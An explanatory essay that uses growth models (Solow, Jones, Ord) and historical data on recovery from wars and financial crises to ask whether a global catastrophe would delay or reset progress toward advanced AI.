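# Would a global catastrophe reset or merely delay progress toward advanced AI?

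## What it would mean to delay or reset AI progress

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity or disables much of the world economy without causing extinction. The usual examples are nuclear war, a severe pandemic and a collapse of world trade. Any of these would interrupt the development of artificial intelligence, which depends on expensive chips, large amounts of electricity and scarce specialists. It is much less clear what would happen afterwards. Progress would be delayed if companies and governments resumed the work where it stopped, some years late. It would be reset if they lost so much equipment and knowledge that their successors had to start again from a much earlier stage of technology, perhaps taking a different route.

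Interest in the question mostly concerns AI more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Alignment is the task of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or humanity intend, and alignment methods remain imperfect.

The answer matters first for AI timelines, which are forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but a war or a pandemic would slow progress without anyone in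 the industry choosing it. How far that possibility should move a forecast depends on how likely a catastrophe is before the forecast date and how long it would delay progress. A catastrophe is less likely to come first if the forecast date is near. If the chance of one were 1% a year (an invented figure), the chance would be about 18% within twenty years but only 1% within the next year. The delay could be anything from a few months to more than a century.

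Whether a catastrophe delays or resets AI progress also matters for the risk from AI. A delay might give alignment researchers more time, provided they survive and can still work. A reset might wipe out what they have learned, leaving a later civilisation to face the same problem with less knowledge. So people who agree that a catastrophe would be terrible can still disagree about whether the interruption would make eventual superintelligence safer or more dangerous.

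### Four outcomes

A chart of AI capability over time, drawn on a logarithmic scale, shows steady doubling as a straight rising line. If a catastrophe makes the line flatten or fall, it might then continue in four ways.

In a *rebound*, growth after the loss is faster than before until it returns to its old path. In a *delay*, growth resumes at its old rate from a lower level, so every later milestone arrives a fixed number of years late. A *trend change* is a lasting change in the growth rate itself. If growth is slower, the gap from the old path widens every year. If it is faster, as it might be if governments at war poured money into AI, progress eventually overtakes the old path and milestones start to arrive early. A *reset* is a return to a much earlier technological stage, which may last a long time. Rebuilding need not follow the old path, since people with different resources, institutions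 and surviving records may build different things.

To illustrate the differences, suppose that a catastrophe strikes at the start of 2027 and that, without it, AI would have reached one milestone at the start of 2030 and another at the start of 2040.

| Outcome | Milestone due in 2030 | Milestone due in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound, complete before 2040 | 2033 | 2040 |
| Delay of five years | 2035 | 2045 |
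| Trend change to half the old rate | 2033 | 2053 |
| Reset | next century, if at all | later still, or by another route |

An observer in 2033 could not tell the rebound from the lasting slowdown, and would think the plain delay was worse than either. They can be told apart only at the later milestone. Historical evidence has the same problem wherever the record after a shock is short.

Economists have drawn similar curves for national income. Hsiang and Jina (2014), in *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth*, studied tropical cyclones between 1950 and 2008 and began with four hypotheses from earlier literature. "Recovery to trend" is a rebound. "No recovery" is a delay, in which output may keep growing but stays below its old path. Output ends up above the old path in the other two, under "creative destruction" because replacing the losses stimulates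 the economy, and under "build back better" because modern equipment replaces outdated equipment. None of the hypotheses describes a reset, presumably because no cyclone has set a country back a century. Hsiang and Jina found no recovery within 20 years. A storm in the 90th percentile left income per head 7.4% lower 20 years later, which they equate with undoing 3.7 years of average development.

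That conversion from a percentage into years depends on how fast the quantity grows. If a quantity doubles every T years and a shock removes a fraction x of it, regrowth at the old rate takes T × log₂(1/(1 − x)) years. An income growing at 2% a year needs nearly four years to make up a 7.4% loss. A quantity that doubles every 3.6 months, as one measure of AI capability now does, would make up the same loss in under two weeks and a 90% loss in about a year. But the formula assumes that growth immediately resumes at the old rate, which is uncertain after a catastrophe because the rate depends on chips, power and people that may no longer be there.

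*General capability* (Lewis 2026) argues that AI capability has no proper unit. Every available measure tracks something related to capability but not identical with it, so one step on a benchmark may be a large gain in real capability or almost none. If so, it is hard to say what "capability fell by half" would mean. Lost years are a safer measure of a setback than lost capability, at least where the milestones are concrete, because one only has to recognise a milestone to find that it came six years late.

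### AI in December 2026

The nonprofit METR measures an AI model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put the horizon of the best models at about 50 minutes and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

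A model with a week-long time horizon may still be unable to do a week of an experienced employee's job. METR's regular measurements use tasks whose results a program can check, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Models do worse on work that calls for judgment. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

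The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong.

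A pause that began now would start from a higher level of capability than one that began ten years ago, when there were no comparable models to preserve. Today's models are stored as weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained system, and people can copy these as a file. If a catastrophe ended all training tomorrow, the files would remain, and people could keep using them wherever they still had suitable machines and electricity. On the chart, capability would then go flat. It would fall only if survivors lost the weights or every machine able to run them.

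### The inputs to AI progress

AI progress depends on compute, algorithms, data, skilled people, money and electricity. A catastrophe can destroy some of these inputs but only scatter or idle others, and idle inputs can come back into use quickly.

Compute is computing power, mostly from specialised chips, which developers use to train and run models. It is the input most exposed to physical destruction, because fire or blast can wreck both the data centres that house the chips and the fabs, the factories that make them. Even undamaged chips fail with age, so the stock shrinks unless someone replaces them. Some losses of compute are temporary. If an undamaged data centre loses power, its owners can switch it on again when the grid returns. Electricity supply can also be either destroyed or interrupted. War can destroy power stations and transmission lines, whereas a pandemic or a trade collapse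 would more likely leave them standing without enough staff, fuel or spare parts.

Algorithms are the methods developers use to turn compute and data into a capable model. Many are published as papers and code, with copies all over the world, and it is hard to imagine one event destroying them all. But a catastrophe could easily leave the people who needed a method unable to find it or read the disk that held it. Some of the method is also tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and written records do not fully convey. Data (the text, images, code and practice problems from which models learn) can also be copied, but large collections need a lot of working storage that somebody maintains.

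Skilled people include chip engineers, electricians and machine operators as well as AI researchers. A catastrophe can kill them, or it can send the survivors to other countries, into armies or into farming, where their skills persist for a while but go unused. Money is the input that a catastrophe can least destroy physically, but its effect on AI progress depends on what it can buy and where its owners spend it. Investors may pull out, and governments may spend everything on relief and reconstruction, or they may decide that AI is a weapon and spend more on it than before.

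By late 2026, the labour of AI systems themselves is arguably a seventh input. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic is running at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. If the figure of 1.7 is about right, an outage that disabled the AI assistants but left every human researcher able to work would cut the pace of progress by roughly 40%.

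AI systems now do some of the work of AI research. That work stops if the compute is lost, so losing chips would set research back more now than it would have a few years ago. If model weights and some data centres survived but many researchers did not, AI systems could do part of the missing researchers' work. They could not yet do all of it. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and models remain weakest at this kind of work.

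None of these inputs is much use alone, so the scarcest one tends to limit progress after a shock. An event that mostly left inputs idle would make a rebound more likely, especially if researchers kept having ideas in the meantime. That would build up an overhang, a stock of unused knowledge or compute that lets progress jump once a constraint lifts. An event that destroyed fabs and killed engineers would make a delay or a slower trend more likely. For a reset, survivors would also have to lose much of the knowledge, or the kind of society that can use it.

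### A scale of severity

"Catastrophe" covers events of very different size, and evidence about one may say little about another. Four levels are enough for most purposes:

1. A regional war that stops chip supply. Most of the world economy keeps running, so strictly this falls short of a global catastrophe. It belongs on the scale because a handful of fabs, mainly in East Asia, make nearly all the most advanced chips.
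2. A world depression. Output and trade fall steeply and stay low for years. Factories, power stations and people survive, many of them without work.
3. A nuclear war or pandemic that kills a large minority of humanity, say between a tenth and a half. The war would also destroy cities and equipment, which the pandemic would leave standing.
4. A collapse that kills 90% or more. At most some 800 million people would remain. Here a catastrophic setback, the philosopher William MacAskill's term for a return to the technology of at least 100 years before, becomes a serious possibility.

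The order is based on overall harm to people and economies, which may not match the harm to AI progress. A depression that left every fab intact could delay AI less than a regional war that ruined the most important ones. A pandemic could leave the machines undamaged but kill the people who know how to run them. It is also unclear where an event that killed 60 or 70% of people would belong, because the order goes from a large minority straight to 90%.

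The level also doesn't determine the outcome. A depression might lead to a rebound, as idle chips and engineers went back to work, or equally to a trend change, if investors who had lost heavily on AI never again financed it on the same scale.

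## What growth models predict after a large loss

Growth models are equations for how stocks of machines, people and knowledge accumulate. Economists built most of them to explain ordinary growth, but anyone can use them to study a large loss by reducing one of the stocks and calculating what follows. The result depends heavily on which stock shrinks and what makes it grow back.

### The delay formula

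The formula for turning a percentage loss into lost years also works with a yearly growth factor, G, in place of the doubling time. If a stock loses a fraction f and growth then resumes unchanged, the setback in years is

ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln G.

An economy growing 2% a year that loses 26% of its output needs ln(1/0.74)/ln(1.02), or about 15 years, to recover. A stock that triples every year makes up a 90% loss in about two years. AI chips are close to this second case. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the total stock is growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year.

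Two years is probably too optimistic, though, because an event that destroyed 90% of chips would be unlikely to leave the fabs that replace them intact. Suppose growth also slows from a factor of 3 a year to a factor of 1.3 (an invented figure), and some AI milestone needs a hundred times today's stock.

| Case | Years to a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|
| No loss, growth of 3 times a year | 4 |
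| 90% loss, growth of 3 times a year | 6 |
| No loss, growth of 1.3 times a year | 18 |
| 90% loss, growth of 1.3 times a year | 26 |

The loss alone delays progress by about two years, and the slowdown alone by more than 13. Together they delay it by 22 years, because the survivors also have to replace the lost chips at the slower rate.

The setback depends heavily on how long the slowdown lasts. If annual tripling resumed after five years, the total setback would level off at about six years, so the catastrophe would only delay progress. If growth never sped up again, the gap would keep widening, and a ten-thousandfold increase would come more than 35 years late. So the growth rate after a catastrophe can matter more than the size of the initial loss, and the formula cannot determine that rate.

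### Destroyed capital and the Solow model

The standard model of rebuilding bears the name of the economist Robert Solow. Output Y depends on capital K (machines and buildings), labour L and technology A:

Y = K^α (AL)^(1−α), with dK/dt = sY − δK.

People invest a share s of output in new capital, and a share δ of existing capital wears out each year. The exponent on capital, α, is usually about one third. Because α is below one, each extra machine adds less output than the one before, so the return on capital is highest where capital is scarce.

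If half the capital disappears and every worker survives, output falls by only 21%, since workers can share the remaining machines, and the return on an extra machine rises by 59%. Investment also falls by 21%, but the capital stock is half its former size, so it grows at a faster rate. If the economy had been growing 3% a year and 5% of capital wears out annually, output at first grows about 4.6% a year. It closes roughly half the gap with its earlier growth path in 13 years and three quarters in 26. The rebound would be faster if the high returns led people to invest a larger share of their income or attracted money from undamaged countries.

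In the Solow model, the economy returns to its old growth path because technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever happens to the economy. That assumption is reasonable for a disaster in one country, whose engineers can later adopt what the rest of the world has invented, but it is much less plausible for a global catastrophe.

The model predicts no such recovery after a loss of people, because nothing in its equations replaces the missing workers. If half the workers die and the capital survives, total output falls by 37% at first. Output per survivor is 26% higher, because each has twice as much capital to work with. But the smaller workforce cannot maintain all that capital, so total output drifts down until it is 50% below its old path.

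Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, consider a nuclear war that kills half the population and destroys half the capital. Each survivor then has as much capital as before, so wages and returns are unchanged and there is no shortage of capital to drive a rebound. The economy is half its former size and grows at its old rate, which at 2% a year puts total output 35 years behind. Output per person does not fall, but that would be little help to AI developers, because a chip fab costs about the same to build however few people share the cost.

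### Lost researchers and the Jones model

If technology stops improving by itself, somebody has to do the research. The Stanford economist Charles Jones built a model around this point:

dA/dt = θ L^λ A^φ, with φ below 1.

Here A is the stock of knowledge, L is now the number of researchers and θ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If it is below 1, twice as many researchers make less than twice as many discoveries. The exponent φ captures how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. With φ kept below 1, each further percentage improvement takes more research than the last. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, mostly writes β for 1 − φ, so the higher β is, the faster ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, knowledge eventually grows at rate λn/β. Economists call the model "semi-endogenous" because research inside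 the model produces growth, but the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which is set outside the model.

Jones draws his values of β from work with Nicholas Bloom and others. The density of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971, but by the end of the period each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. That gives a β of about 0.2. β is about 3 for the American economy as a whole and 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans.

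Now suppose that half of all researchers die, and that the number of survivors then grows 1% a year, as the whole workforce did before. The equation destroys no knowledge in this case, but new knowledge arrives more slowly. With λ at 1, growth halves immediately. Solving the equation gives the lag behind the old path:

| Years since the loss | Years behind the old path |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 9½ |
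| 50 | 22 |
| 100 | 38 |
| 200 | 57 |
| In the very long run | about 70 |

A population that has been halved and grows 1% a year takes 70 years to regain its former size. The delay in progress approaches the same 70 years for any β, because on a steady path knowledge depends on the number of researchers, and each level of knowledge is reached only when the workforce is large enough. The loss therefore causes a delay, but few people would recognise it as one, because the growth rate takes about 110 years to get halfway back to normal, and until then the loss looks like a change in trend.

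In an older family of models, including Paul Romer's, β is zero and a large loss of researchers changes the growth trend. Growth depends directly on the number of researchers, so halving a constant research workforce permanently halves the growth rate. The finding that ideas get harder to find counts against those models.

I would not apply the 70 years directly to AI.

Some growth models assume that research can grow only as fast as the population, but for a long time it has grown faster. Jones attributes only about 20% of American growth since 1950 to population growth, and the rest to more schooling, a larger share of people in research and a better use of talent. He also counts fewer than 10 million full-time researchers worldwide, one or two in every thousand people, which leaves survivors plenty of room to recruit. Research employment in the richer countries, China and Russia grew about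 3% a year between 2003 and 2018. At that rate, a workforce cut in half would take 23 years to return to its former size. Estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues show staff numbers at the leading AI companies recently doubling or tripling each year. At that pace, recovery would take a year or less.

All these figures come from the delay formula, where G is the growth of the research workforce. After a catastrophe, G depends on whether schools, universities and employers can still train survivors as researchers. New recruits would also lack the tacit knowledge of the dead, some of which people learn only by running a production line. And some surviving researchers might leave to grow food, which would shrink the research workforce by more than the number of researchers killed.

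The same equation also applies when knowledge itself is lost. If half of it disappears, every researcher survives and β is 3, knowledge then grows eight times as fast as before, because the easier discoveries can be made again. The setback is initially about 200 years of research, but it shrinks to under 40 within a century. Even this loss, the closest the model comes to a reset, is followed by a rebound. The calculation is too pessimistic in that rediscovery should be easier than discovery wherever books survive, but it is also too optimistic because it assumes that society still pays for research. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) derives a related model in which the recovery can overshoot. Ideas become so hard to find that knowledge declines, which makes innovation easy again, and the cycle can repeat.

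### If the population does not regrow

A delay of fixed length requires the number of researchers to start growing again. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, works out what happens if population shrinks indefinitely at a rate η. Knowledge then levels off at

A* = A₀ (1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β),

where A₀ is today's knowledge and g its current growth rate. He calls this the "Empty Planet" result. With knowledge growing 1% a year at the start and population falling 1% a year, living standards end up only 60 to 90% above today's, depending on the values of β and λ.

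A catastrophe lowers that ceiling. With β at 3 and λ at 1, knowledge would level off 59% above its present level without a catastrophe, but only 36% above it if half the researchers died first. A technology that needed 50% more knowledge than the world now has would arrive only if there were no catastrophe. Knowledge in a small but stable population has no such ceiling. It keeps rising, though ever more slowly, and half as many researchers take twice as long to do the same amount of work.

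In *With a Whimper*, Geruso and Spears (2023) doubt that a shrunken population can be counted on to regrow, even in peacetime. Two thirds of people live in countries where women have too few children to replace their generation. Among women born since 1950, average lifetime births fell below 1.9 in 27 countries with good records, and the average has not risen above 2 again in any of them. Geruso and Spears cite a forecast with a 90% chance that world fertility stays below replacement until 2300. They think a smaller population might be unable to sustain a complex modern economy, because it would have fewer innovators, less room for specialists and fewer people to share fixed costs. Their fertility data come from decades without a global catastrophe, so the data are most relevant to an event that leaves modern life largely intact.

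Alexandrie and Eden compare three theories of how people decide to have children:

- If social norms set family size, survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway. A population that falls by half stays half as large as it would have been.
- In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. Survivors have more land each, become richer and have more children until the old numbers return.
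- In the Barro–Becker model, higher wages let parents afford more children but also make time spent raising them more costly. With the values that Alexandrie and Eden choose, the population partly recovers from losses below about 13%, while larger losses grow worse over time.

They warn against drawing strong conclusions from the third result. Only the Malthusian model clearly implies recovery, and they note that it fits modern societies badly, because fertility has fallen as incomes have risen. It might fit again if a collapse sent survivors back to farming. But then the strongest argument for regrowth would apply mainly to societies that had already suffered a reset and were a long way from being able to do AI research.

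### If AI systems do the research

AI systems could loosen the tie between research and births. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out a version of the Jones equation in which they do all the research. The amount of research labour is then C × A, where C is compute and A is now the efficiency with which AI systems use it. Substituting this for L gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β),

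where δ is a constant for research productivity. After a catastrophe, the speed of recovery depends on how fast people can replace chips.

The delay depends heavily on whether compute starts growing again. Suppose AI would have reached a certain level of efficiency in two years with compute tripling annually, but 90% of the compute disappears. With λ at 1, AI reaches that level after four years if tripling resumes at once. If nobody can make new chips, the remaining 10% needs 73 years to do the same research, and few chips would last that long. With λ at ½, meaning extra compute helps less, it needs about 12 years without new chips. Human researchers would shorten these times, but Ord's equation leaves them out.

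In a version of the model that Jones describes, machines do a share α of research tasks and knowledge grows at n/(β − α), so more automation means faster growth. But losing half the people still delays progress by 70 years in the end, because the number of machines depends on the size of the economy, and so on the number of people. Growth stops depending on population only when α reaches β, at which point it accelerates without limit. Automating a fifth of research tasks would be enough if β is 0.2, as for chips, but even automating all of them would not be enough if β is 3. Jones has doubts about this model, since a century of better research tools has not raised American growth.

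Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI research is to such a threshold, where progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stayed fixed. By their rough calculation, each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and it is rising. Because AI research is still below the threshold, a catastrophe today that only stopped the number of researchers and chips from growing would slow progress. Once AI research passed the threshold, progress could speed up on whatever hardware survived, at least until something else ran short.

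The threshold may be close, since *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) expects AI to do most AI research and development within a few years. But a surplus of AI researchers would not make up for a lack of chips to run experiments on. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, so damage to one link can severely disrupt the whole chain. He is discussing the misuse of AI, but the same reasoning applies to the loss of a supplier. Funding could also be a weak link. AI revenue now pays for more chips, which lead to better AI and more revenue, and a depression could interrupt that loop even if no machines were damaged.

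### How to tell the outcomes apart

Comparing the lag behind the old growth path at two dates would eventually show whether a catastrophe had reset progress or only delayed it, but in the Jones model the lag grows for more than a century before it levels off. Examining the stocks that drive growth would show this sooner.

| Model | Rebound | Delay | Trend change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solow | Returns on capital are unusually high and output grows faster than before | Returns and growth are normal, but there are fewer people and machines | Returns are normal, but output keeps growing more slowly or faster than before |
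| Jones | The research workforce grows faster than before, back towards its old path | The workforce grows at its old rate from a lower level | The workforce grows at a lastingly different rate, or shrinks |
| Ord | Compute grows faster than before, back towards its old path | Compute grows at its old rate from a lower level | Compute grows at a lastingly different rate, or shrinks |

A few years of chip production figures might be enough to tell whether the catastrophe had reset growth in compute or only delayed it. The research workforce would take longer to judge. Governments could count new recruits within a decade, but children born after the catastrophe would not start work as researchers for about 25 years.

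## How national output has recovered from wars and depressions

Growth models cannot determine how fast an economy would grow after a catastrophe. The history of individual countries gives some idea, because dozens have lost a tenth or more of their output to war, depression or financial collapse. Economists disagree about whether such countries eventually return to their old growth path. In the estimates with the longest horizon, recovery takes more than half a century on average.

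### Does a loss of output fade?

Suppose a country's output normally grows 2% a year, falls by 20% in a war and then grows 2% a year again. It passes its pre-war peak after about 11 years, which most people would call a recovery, but it is still 20% below where it would have been without the war. The war has therefore delayed growth, and output has not rebounded to its earlier trend.

Economists often test for a rebound with an equation like

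y_t = a + bt + θ y_{t−1} + e_t.

Here y is the logarithm of output, a and b set its trend, and e is the shock in a given year. A share θ^k of any shock remains after k years. If θ is 0.9, 12% of a loss is left after 20 years. If θ is 1, the loss never fades, and economists say output has a "unit root".

Most economists once treated recessions as temporary dips below a steady trend. Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser challenged this view in 1982. They tested 14 American economic series, including output, wages and prices, for a unit root, which would mean that shocks have permanent effects. They could rule one out only for the unemployment rate.

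Failing to rule out a unit root is weak evidence that there is one. If θ is 0.97, more than half of a loss remains after 20 years and about a fifth after 50. With only a few decades of noisy data, tests often lack the power to distinguish such a slow recovery from a permanent loss. Later researchers have tried better tests without reaching a conclusive answer, as Ćorić and Škrabić Perić (2023) note in *Recovery from economic disasters*. But AI forecasts depend less on whether a loss is strictly permanent than on how much of it remains after 10 or 20 years, which economists can estimate directly.

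### Three conflicting estimates

In 1995 Dan Ben-David and David Papell examined output records for 16 countries, some 130 years long, to find when each country's growth path broke. Most countries had grown steadily for decades before a sudden drop, typically around a world war or the Great Depression. Output per head then grew at roughly double its earlier rate for decades, even after it had overtaken the old path. This is the most hopeful result in this literature, but it doesn't show that the drop caused the faster growth, since trade and technology also changed a great deal in those decades.

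Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for a later period. They used data from 190 countries from 1960 to 2001 to estimate the average path of output after financial crises, civil wars and political crises. After a financial crisis, growth returned to its normal rate but with no significant rebound, so the loss persisted. Of the three, only civil wars were followed by a partial rebound. The IMF's *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (2018) puts the lasting losses in the 2008 study at 5% of output for balance-of-payments crises, 10% for banking crises and 15% when both struck together.

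The result for civil wars depended on how Cerra and Saxena coded them. They marked the start of each banking crisis but every year of each civil war, then plotted how output responded to a single marked year. Their chart therefore showed the effect of one year of fighting and mixed later war years with years of recovery. Mueller (2012), in a comment on *Growth Dynamics*, corrected this and found that the average civil war reduces output by 18%, more than any other type of crisis in Cerra and Saxena's data. When Mueller simulated five years of civil war, output fell by more than 20% and recovered only slightly.

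Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues (2010), in *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, estimated that roughly half of the fall in consumption during an average disaster is later made up. Their model, fitted to consumer spending in 24 countries since 1890, allows each disaster to have both temporary and permanent effects. The average disaster lasted six years and cut consumption by about 30%. In the version published in 2013, the estimated fall is about 27% and the permanent loss about 14%.

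Nakamura and colleagues had too few disasters to estimate separate patterns for each country and period, so they had to assume that disasters are equally persistent in all of them. Most of the disasters in their data date from the two world wars and the Depression. Consumption may also recover more than the economy as a whole, since a wartime government diverts output from consumers to the army until the war ends.

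### Sixty years after a disaster

Ćorić and Škrabić Perić followed economies for much longer. They define an economic disaster as a cumulative fall of at least 10% in output or consumption over one or more years. Their main dataset contains 180 disasters and covers output per head in 38 countries, starting as early as 1790 for the United States and ending in 2009. A second dataset contains 204 disasters and covers 182 countries between 1950 and 2017.

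They began with a unit-root test designed for very bad years, and in almost every country it failed to rule out a permanent loss. Because such tests have so little statistical power, they then measured the losses directly. For each number of years from 0 to 60 after the start of a disaster, they ran a separate regression to estimate the gap between output and the level the country's average growth would have produced. Using separate regressions prevents a small modelling error from building up over the decades. The regressions also allowed for further disasters within the period.

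| Countries | Largest loss | Loss after 20 years | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 38 | 26% within 4 years | 20% | 8% after 53 years, about zero after 60 |
| OECD members | 27% within 4 years | 13% | Some loss until year 57 |
| Non-members | 30% in year 13 | 28% | 7% after 60 years |
| 182 countries since 1950 | 34% in year 11 | 27% | 23% after 40 years |

Assuming 2% growth, the delay formula puts the average country in the main dataset about 15 years behind its old path when output stops falling, 11 years behind after 20 years, and four years behind after 53. Output rebounds very slowly, with growth only about 0.4 percentage points a year above normal from about the fifth year. Researchers who track output for only five or ten years could easily miss this rebound, and Ćorić and Škrabić Perić point out that such researchers often call the losses permanent.

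The average combines richer and poorer countries, whose recoveries differ greatly. Both groups lose about 27% in the first four years. Members of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, then start to recover, while output in the other countries falls further behind for another nine years.

Recoveries do not seem to have become faster since the Second World War. After 20 years, the loss of output in the post-war data is almost the same as the loss for countries outside the OECD in the older data. But the post-war disasters happened almost entirely in poorer countries, and only four of the 180 disasters in the main dataset struck an OECD member after the war. There is therefore hardly any evidence about how a modern rich economy recovers from a fall of 10% or more. This gap matters for AI because so much of the industry is in rich countries.

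The cause of a disaster also seems to matter. Ćorić and Škrabić Perić linked 50 disasters to wars and 99 to financial crises that had broken out in the same year or the year before. The disasters linked to wars were deeper, but output recovered from them sooner. This agrees with Cerra and Saxena's original finding, and Mueller's objection doesn't apply, because Ćorić and Škrabić Perić marked only the start of each disaster. The kind of war probably explains much of the difference from Mueller's result. Their long historical record includes the world wars, after which several industrial countries grew very fast, whereas Mueller studied civil wars since 1960. The comparison between wars and financial crises is rough, because many disasters involved both.

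Some of the measured losses may not be real. American output fell by more than 10% between 1945 and 1947, most likely because the country stopped making weapons and sent its soldiers home, but the fall counts as a disaster in the data. To check for this, Ćorić and Škrabić Perić removed 69 disasters that followed a decade of unusually fast growth. The size and persistence of the average loss barely changed.

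### Newer studies of war

Three recent studies estimate how much a war lowers output in the country where it is fought. *The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that a war of average intensity lowers output by almost 10%, based on data for 60 countries since 1870. *The Economic Consequences of War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) puts the average fall at 12% over the past 75 years, with no recovery after a decade. *Macroeconomics of War and Recovery* (Balima, Ladreit and colleagues, 2026), which covers 194 countries between 1946 and 2024, estimates a loss of 7% after five years and 11% after ten.

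These averages depend on which wars the researchers count. Federle and colleagues found a fall of 30% in a 2024 draft limited to large wars between states. Balima and colleagues' estimate roughly doubles when they include only wars that killed at least 100 people per million in battle. The larger figures are more relevant to a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war, but even they come from much less destructive events.

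Balima and colleagues also studied what happened to output after fighting stopped in 158 cases. Where peace lasted at least five years, output gained about 3.8% over that time compared with countries that had seen no conflict. That is about half of what a country typically loses in the five years after a war breaks out. Where fighting resumed within five years, output did not recover.

These countries did not have the postwar investment boom that the Solow model predicts. Balima and colleagues found that workers came back, as soldiers took civilian jobs and refugees returned, but found little evidence that capital or productivity recovered. Records of some five million firms in 53 countries showed a similar pattern. This is probably because investors remained uncertain about the peace and firms could not borrow enough to rebuild. That is a bad sign for chip production, which needs enormous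 investment long before it earns anything. A more encouraging sign is that firms in capital-intensive industries, exporters and firms with sound finances gained more in employment and productivity than others.

Lasting losses can also follow when nothing has been destroyed. Output in the advanced economies stayed far below its earlier trend for more than a decade after the 2008 financial crisis, as Cerra, Fatás and Saxena (2023) describe in *Hysteresis and Business Cycles*, a review of research on persistent losses. They wrote amid concern that COVID-19 would cause lasting losses too. It is too early to be sure whether it did, since less than seven years have passed and a slow recovery would have barely begun to show. COVID-19 is in any case a weak guide to a much worse pandemic, because world output fell by only about 3% in 2020.

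### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of trend. Imagine a country that grew 1% a year, lost 20% of its output and has grown 2% a year ever since. Three economists with the same data could reach three conclusions:

| Trend used for comparison | Time to recover |
|---|---|
| 1% a year, the rate before the loss | 23 years |
| 1.5% a year, the average of the two rates | 45 years |
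| 2% a year, the rate since the loss | Never |

Ben-David and Papell compared countries with their earlier path, which is one reason their result looks so favourable. Ćorić and Škrabić Perić used each country's average growth over the whole record as the baseline. Many of the disasters they studied came shortly before the boom of the 1950s and 1960s, so some of the recovery they measured may reflect growth speeding up generally. They tried to account for this by controlling for developments common to all countries in a given year. The losses were still very persistent, though the estimates became less precise.

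The same problem affects claims about lasting damage from the 2008 financial crisis. If growth was going to slow anyway, because populations were ageing or ideas were getting harder to find, then extending the trend from the good years before the crisis overstates the damage.

There are also fewer than 180 independent cases, because the disasters cluster around the First World War and the influenza of 1918, the Depression, and the Second World War, and many are the same event recorded in different countries. The sample also leaves out some of the worst cases. Nakamura and colleagues could use only countries with unbroken annual figures from before the First World War, and a government that has collapsed is unlikely to compile national accounts.

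Catch-up growth makes it even harder to tell how much of a country's growth after a war is recovery. A country well behind the technological leaders can grow quickly by adopting their machines and methods, as Japan did after 1945. Some of this growth would have happened without the war, but it looks like recovery in the data. A country already at the technological frontier could not grow this way, and neither could the world as a whole.

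### Help from undamaged countries

Nearly all the shocks in these studies left much of the world undamaged. Federle and colleagues found that a country that had imported goods worth 3% of its GDP from the war site lost about 2% of its output, while distant countries with negligible trade were largely unaffected. In Balima and colleagues' data, neighbours and trading partners lost about 1% or less during the first two years, and the losses then faded. A damaged country could therefore import machines, borrow money and use technology that others had kept improving. Even in 1945, the United States, the world's largest economy, had its factories intact.

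Ukraine shows how much this outside help can matter. After Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine's exports collapsed and private investors withdrew their money, but grants, other aid and remittances were so large that the country briefly ran a current account surplus. Balima and colleagues estimate that, across major wars, foreign aid rises by more than 40% within five years. In the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* for April 2026, they concluded that countries recover more strongly when they receive timely finance and aid and creditors restructure their debts early.

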